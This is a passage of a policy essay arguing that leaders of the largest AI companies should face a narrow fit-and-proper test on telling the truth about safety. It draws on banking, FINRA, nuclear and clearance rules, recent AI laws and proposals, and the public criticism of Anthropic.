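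Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Under the British banking test, only willful blindness would show a lack of integrity. Her remark is an opinion, and senators have political reasons to be harsh.

Most of the published testimony concerns what Huang told the public and the government about chips. Several senators want to subpoena the directors, who could explain under oath what he told them before he resigned and why they changed their minds between 17 and 22 November. By 5 December, the committee had authorised a subpoena only for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

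## Should the heads of AI companies face a fit-and-proper test?

The heads of the largest AI companies should face a fit-and-proper test, but only on whether they tell the truth about safety to the people who oversee them. A wider test of character would be too easy for a government to abuse. They currently face neither. British regulators must approve the head of a bank, but no regulator had to approve Sam Altman or Jensen Huang when they first took charge, or Altman when OpenAI reinstated him.

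### What current rules and proposals examine

Three American states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, have each proposed going further.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
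| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Companies' published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with reports of serious incidents due within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Safety controls while companies train and run their models |
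| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Proposal for a federal law | Risk assessments, models, and training runs that the government could block |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal made in July 2026 | Models before release |

As outlined, none of the six involves judging whether the company's head is honest or competent. SB 53 comes closest, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the duty falls on the company, which can pay the fine and keep the executive who made the statement.

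The accord may help in a different way, by letting directors hear about safety from people other than the chief executive. This is roughly the remedy Sharpe proposed for boards in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors that receives reports from all the others. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. But the accord, which President Trump called morally binding, creates no legal duties.

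In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would be well placed to notice if a chief executive gave directors a false account of a model, but someone would have to ask them whether this had happened.

Two older American rules do apply to individuals. A federal court can bar someone from running a public company, but only if they are proved to have committed securities fraud that shows they are unfit to run one. A company that does classified work generally needs security clearances for its most senior manager and its chairman, although a large group can give the work to a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. Clearances exist to protect secrets, so holding one is only modest evidence of how readily someone would report bad news about a product.

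### What FINRA does that the AI proposal leaves out

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. SiliconANGLE describes FINRA as a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The leading AI companies would fund the new body in the same way. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

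Demis Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC.

FINRA registers more than 600,000 people, including the chief executives of brokerage firms. Before a firm registers someone with FINRA, the firm must look into their character, reputation, qualifications and experience. The person discloses past jobs, criminal charges, regulatory penalties and certain customer complaints, and normally has to pass an exam. When someone leaves, the firm has thirty days to tell FINRA why. Anyone can look up a broker's record online, and it can include serious written complaints that nobody has upheld.

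FINRA can also bar people from the industry, and it can bar a broker just for refusing to answer its questions. This rule is useful because the regulator doesn't have to prove the suspected misconduct to act against someone who blocks an inquiry.

Hassabis's proposal copies FINRA's funding and its place under a federal agency, but not its register of people. An AI version of that register would need changes. A broker's customer usually knows how much money they lost, whereas a safety researcher who thinks the chief executive misled the board may have no measurable loss. FINRA can also compare brokers at more than 3,000 firms, while an AI regulator would have perhaps a few dozen people to compare. And publishing untested complaints about a famous executive would prompt more of them, so the AI register should keep complaints confidential until someone has investigated them.

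### A public verdict on Anthropic

There is no formal way to judge whether an AI company can be trusted, so critics have made their judgments in public. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Within a week it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nobel laureates, safety researchers, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

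*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI systems while promoting its work on them to investors, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

These charges are better evidence than most informal reports because outsiders can check them. Anyone can compare two versions of a published safety policy without trusting a witness. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is also harder to justify because the policy is public.

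The number of signatures adds little evidence. A thousand people endorsed one text, and most of them have never worked at Anthropic, so their signatures are nothing like a thousand independent reports. The mix of signatories does make it less likely that the statement is one faction's grudge, though some of them have founded other AI companies or campaign against building advanced AI at all.

The weakest part of the statement is the step from the charges to the verdict. The signatories give no standard for a "safe" company, and they say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. In their view, Anthropic differs because it trades on a reputation for safety. That is a charge of inconsistency, and an inconsistent company can be more or less careful than its competitors.

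The company's public remarks that month defended its record in general terms. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Ten days after the statement, a spokesperson responded to wider criticism by telling Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety and remained true to its vision. Neither reply addresses the February change.

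Amodei's promise is weak evidence, as TEPCO's was in Japan, though a regulator could likewise make it binding. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks from AI, but this is only slight evidence of the company's candour, since securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

The organisers owed Anthropic less than a regulator would have, because they were expressing an opinion and could not bar anyone from anything, and because a company worth about a trillion dollars can respond publicly. Before a regulator could reasonably remove a leader, it would have to turn "not a safe AI company" into specific claims about what particular people knew and said.

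### What a test could look like

The test should cover few people. Britain's financial regulators approve only the most senior managers, and the AI equivalents are the chief executive, the chairman, the head of safety and whoever decides when to train or release a model. That last person may not have an obvious title, so each company would have to name them. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and using the same cut-off for the test would exempt small companies. Staff who can copy or alter the most capable models need a different check, closer to the nuclear access rule, and the company itself could run it.

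Of the Financial Conduct Authority's three criteria, honesty matters most for the heads of AI companies. A test for them should also cover candour towards the company's own board, which the British list doesn't mention. Like the banking test, but unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's misconduct rule, it should count reckless statements as well as deliberate lies. It should exclude forecasts and opinions, because AI executives make many confident predictions and a wrong one is not a lie. Competence is harder to assess, since hardly anyone has run such a company before, but a regulator could at least ask whether candidates understand their own safety framework. Personal debts matter less than they do for a banker, but large shareholdings matter more. According to NPR, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns shares worth over $20 billion, so a decision to delay a model could cost them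 a great deal.

Founders are hard to get independent references for because they have had no recent employer. Huang has run Nvidia since 1993, so a reference covering the last six years would come from Nvidia itself. The regulator could instead require a confidential statement from every director, head of safety and outside auditor who leaves, explaining why they left and describing any time someone misled them. Companies would have to release these people from any promise of silence. The regulator should treat the statements as leads to check, and tell the executive about any allegation before relying on it.

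British banks must review their senior staff every year, but AI companies release new models far more often than that. Particular events would be better triggers for reassessment:

- The board dismisses the chief executive, or accepts a resignation, over honesty.
- An auditor finds that the company gave a materially false account of a model.
- The head of safety leaves unexpectedly.
- The company wants to bring back a leader who left for any of these reasons.

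The last trigger would have applied to both Altman and Huang. A regulator could have read WilmerHale's full findings on Altman, and Nvidia would have had to explain why it was satisfied with Huang's candour. A fixed number of complaints should not be a trigger because, judging by Pei and Strulovici's model, people would be tempted to plan around a known number.

Even a good check would make many mistakes with so few people. Suppose the test covers 30 leaders, 5% of whom habitually deceive their overseers. If the check is as accurate as the email search in the chemical company example, which flagged 60% of deceivers and 3% of honest executives, it would flag on average 0.9 deceivers and 0.9 honest leaders. A flag should therefore start an inquiry, with written confirmation of important statements in the meantime.

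Barring a leader from the whole industry also does more harm than ending one job. If it is three times as harmful to an honest person, the threshold for removal in the earlier example rises from 14.5% to about 29%. Because a ban publicly implies that the person deceived someone, the regulator should have to prove at least one serious false statement to the civil standard. Current leaders should have this protection from the start. If the regulator treated them as newcomers, who must resolve every doubt about themselves, it could remove much of the industry's leadership on rumour.

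The people who decide whether a leader passes should be separate from the investigators, as at the Financial Conduct Authority, and should not work for or own shares in any AI company. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry ones, and that critics still worry about conflicts of interest. The risk is greater in AI, which has so few large companies that an industry panel judging Altman could easily include somebody who works for Elon Musk.

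A barred broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body would need similar government review. It would also need to be quicker than the British system, where nearly six years passed between the Barclays letter about Jeffrey Epstein and the final notice banning Jes Staley. It could reasonably aim to hear urgent cases within a couple of months, with the leader's powers restricted until then.

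### Would rules and audits be enough?

Many people would rather build a system that works no matter who is in charge. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional blog essay whose author was about to join OpenAI, proposes that government-certified private auditors check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans and how they govern their internal research. If auditors could see everything, a chief executive's honesty would matter much less.

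Outside auditors can't yet assess AI companies reliably. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently decide whether outsiders get access to their models, and grant it one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. They add that there is no settled science for assessing what outsiders find. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that OpenAI had proposed and found that most of what it would need to work, including measurement methods and institutions to do the assessing, does not exist. Hyperdimensional concedes that auditors would at first check companies mainly against plans the companies wrote themselves.

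For some years, overseers will depend on leaders to tell them what their most capable systems can do, including those that only company staff use. If a leader conceals a dangerous result, the harm may be irreversible. Insiders have already acted on such worries. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders with such a powerful technology, although some added that personal conflicts played a part. The founders had no regulator to report their concerns to, and they started a competing company.

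A fitness test should not replace audits, though. If a government could afford only one, it should choose auditors with guaranteed access, because they can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. The test would cost little to add. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive. That objection is stronger against approving every model than against checking a few dozen executives at companies that already have large legal departments.

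### Could a government misuse it?

The best argument against the test is that officials could misuse it for political ends. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). 404 Media quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accusing the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through state laws. If officials could also have declared the company's chief executive unfit, they could have made a much more serious threat.

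The government already has considerable informal power over AI companies. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request until the administration approved a wider launch in July 2026. Hyperdimensional complained around then that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. A fitness test with equally unclear requirements would be worse, because a company can change a model to satisfy an official more easily than a person can change a reputation.

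The nuclear industry's history includes a famous abuse of a character test. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power before the present commission did, stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. The charges against him had included his resistance to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules.

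Several safeguards would make this harder to repeat. The law could forbid the regulator to consider political opinions, donations or a refusal to sell to the government. Members of the deciding panel could serve fixed terms, and a court could hear the case afresh. Limiting the test to false statements about safety would give the accused something definite to rebut, which answers much of the complaint that "integrity" is too vague. None of this would stop a determined government from searching through ten years of an opponent's statements for one careless sentence. A country that could not rely on its courts to overturn a decision made that way would be better off without the test.

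### Scarce successors and founders with control

Few people have run a leading AI company, so a barred leader would be hard to replace. But someone who can't be trusted to brief regulators might still lead the company's research while another executive answers to the board and the government. British banks can appoint temporary cover when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. A similar rule would give an AI company time to find a successor, though requiring a succession plan would help more.

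Some founders control their boards, which is a reason to have an outside test, since directors who owe their seats to the chief executive are unlikely to find him unfit. That control also makes the test harder to enforce. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the votes at Meta, so if a regulator barred him from running the company, he could still replace its directors.

Under British banking law, regulators also vet anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank, and an AI test could cover people who control a large share of a company's votes. At Anthropic, it would have to cover more than ordinary shareholdings. NPR reports that an independent trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but that all seven co-founders, with the support of a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. A regulator could require them to get its consent first.
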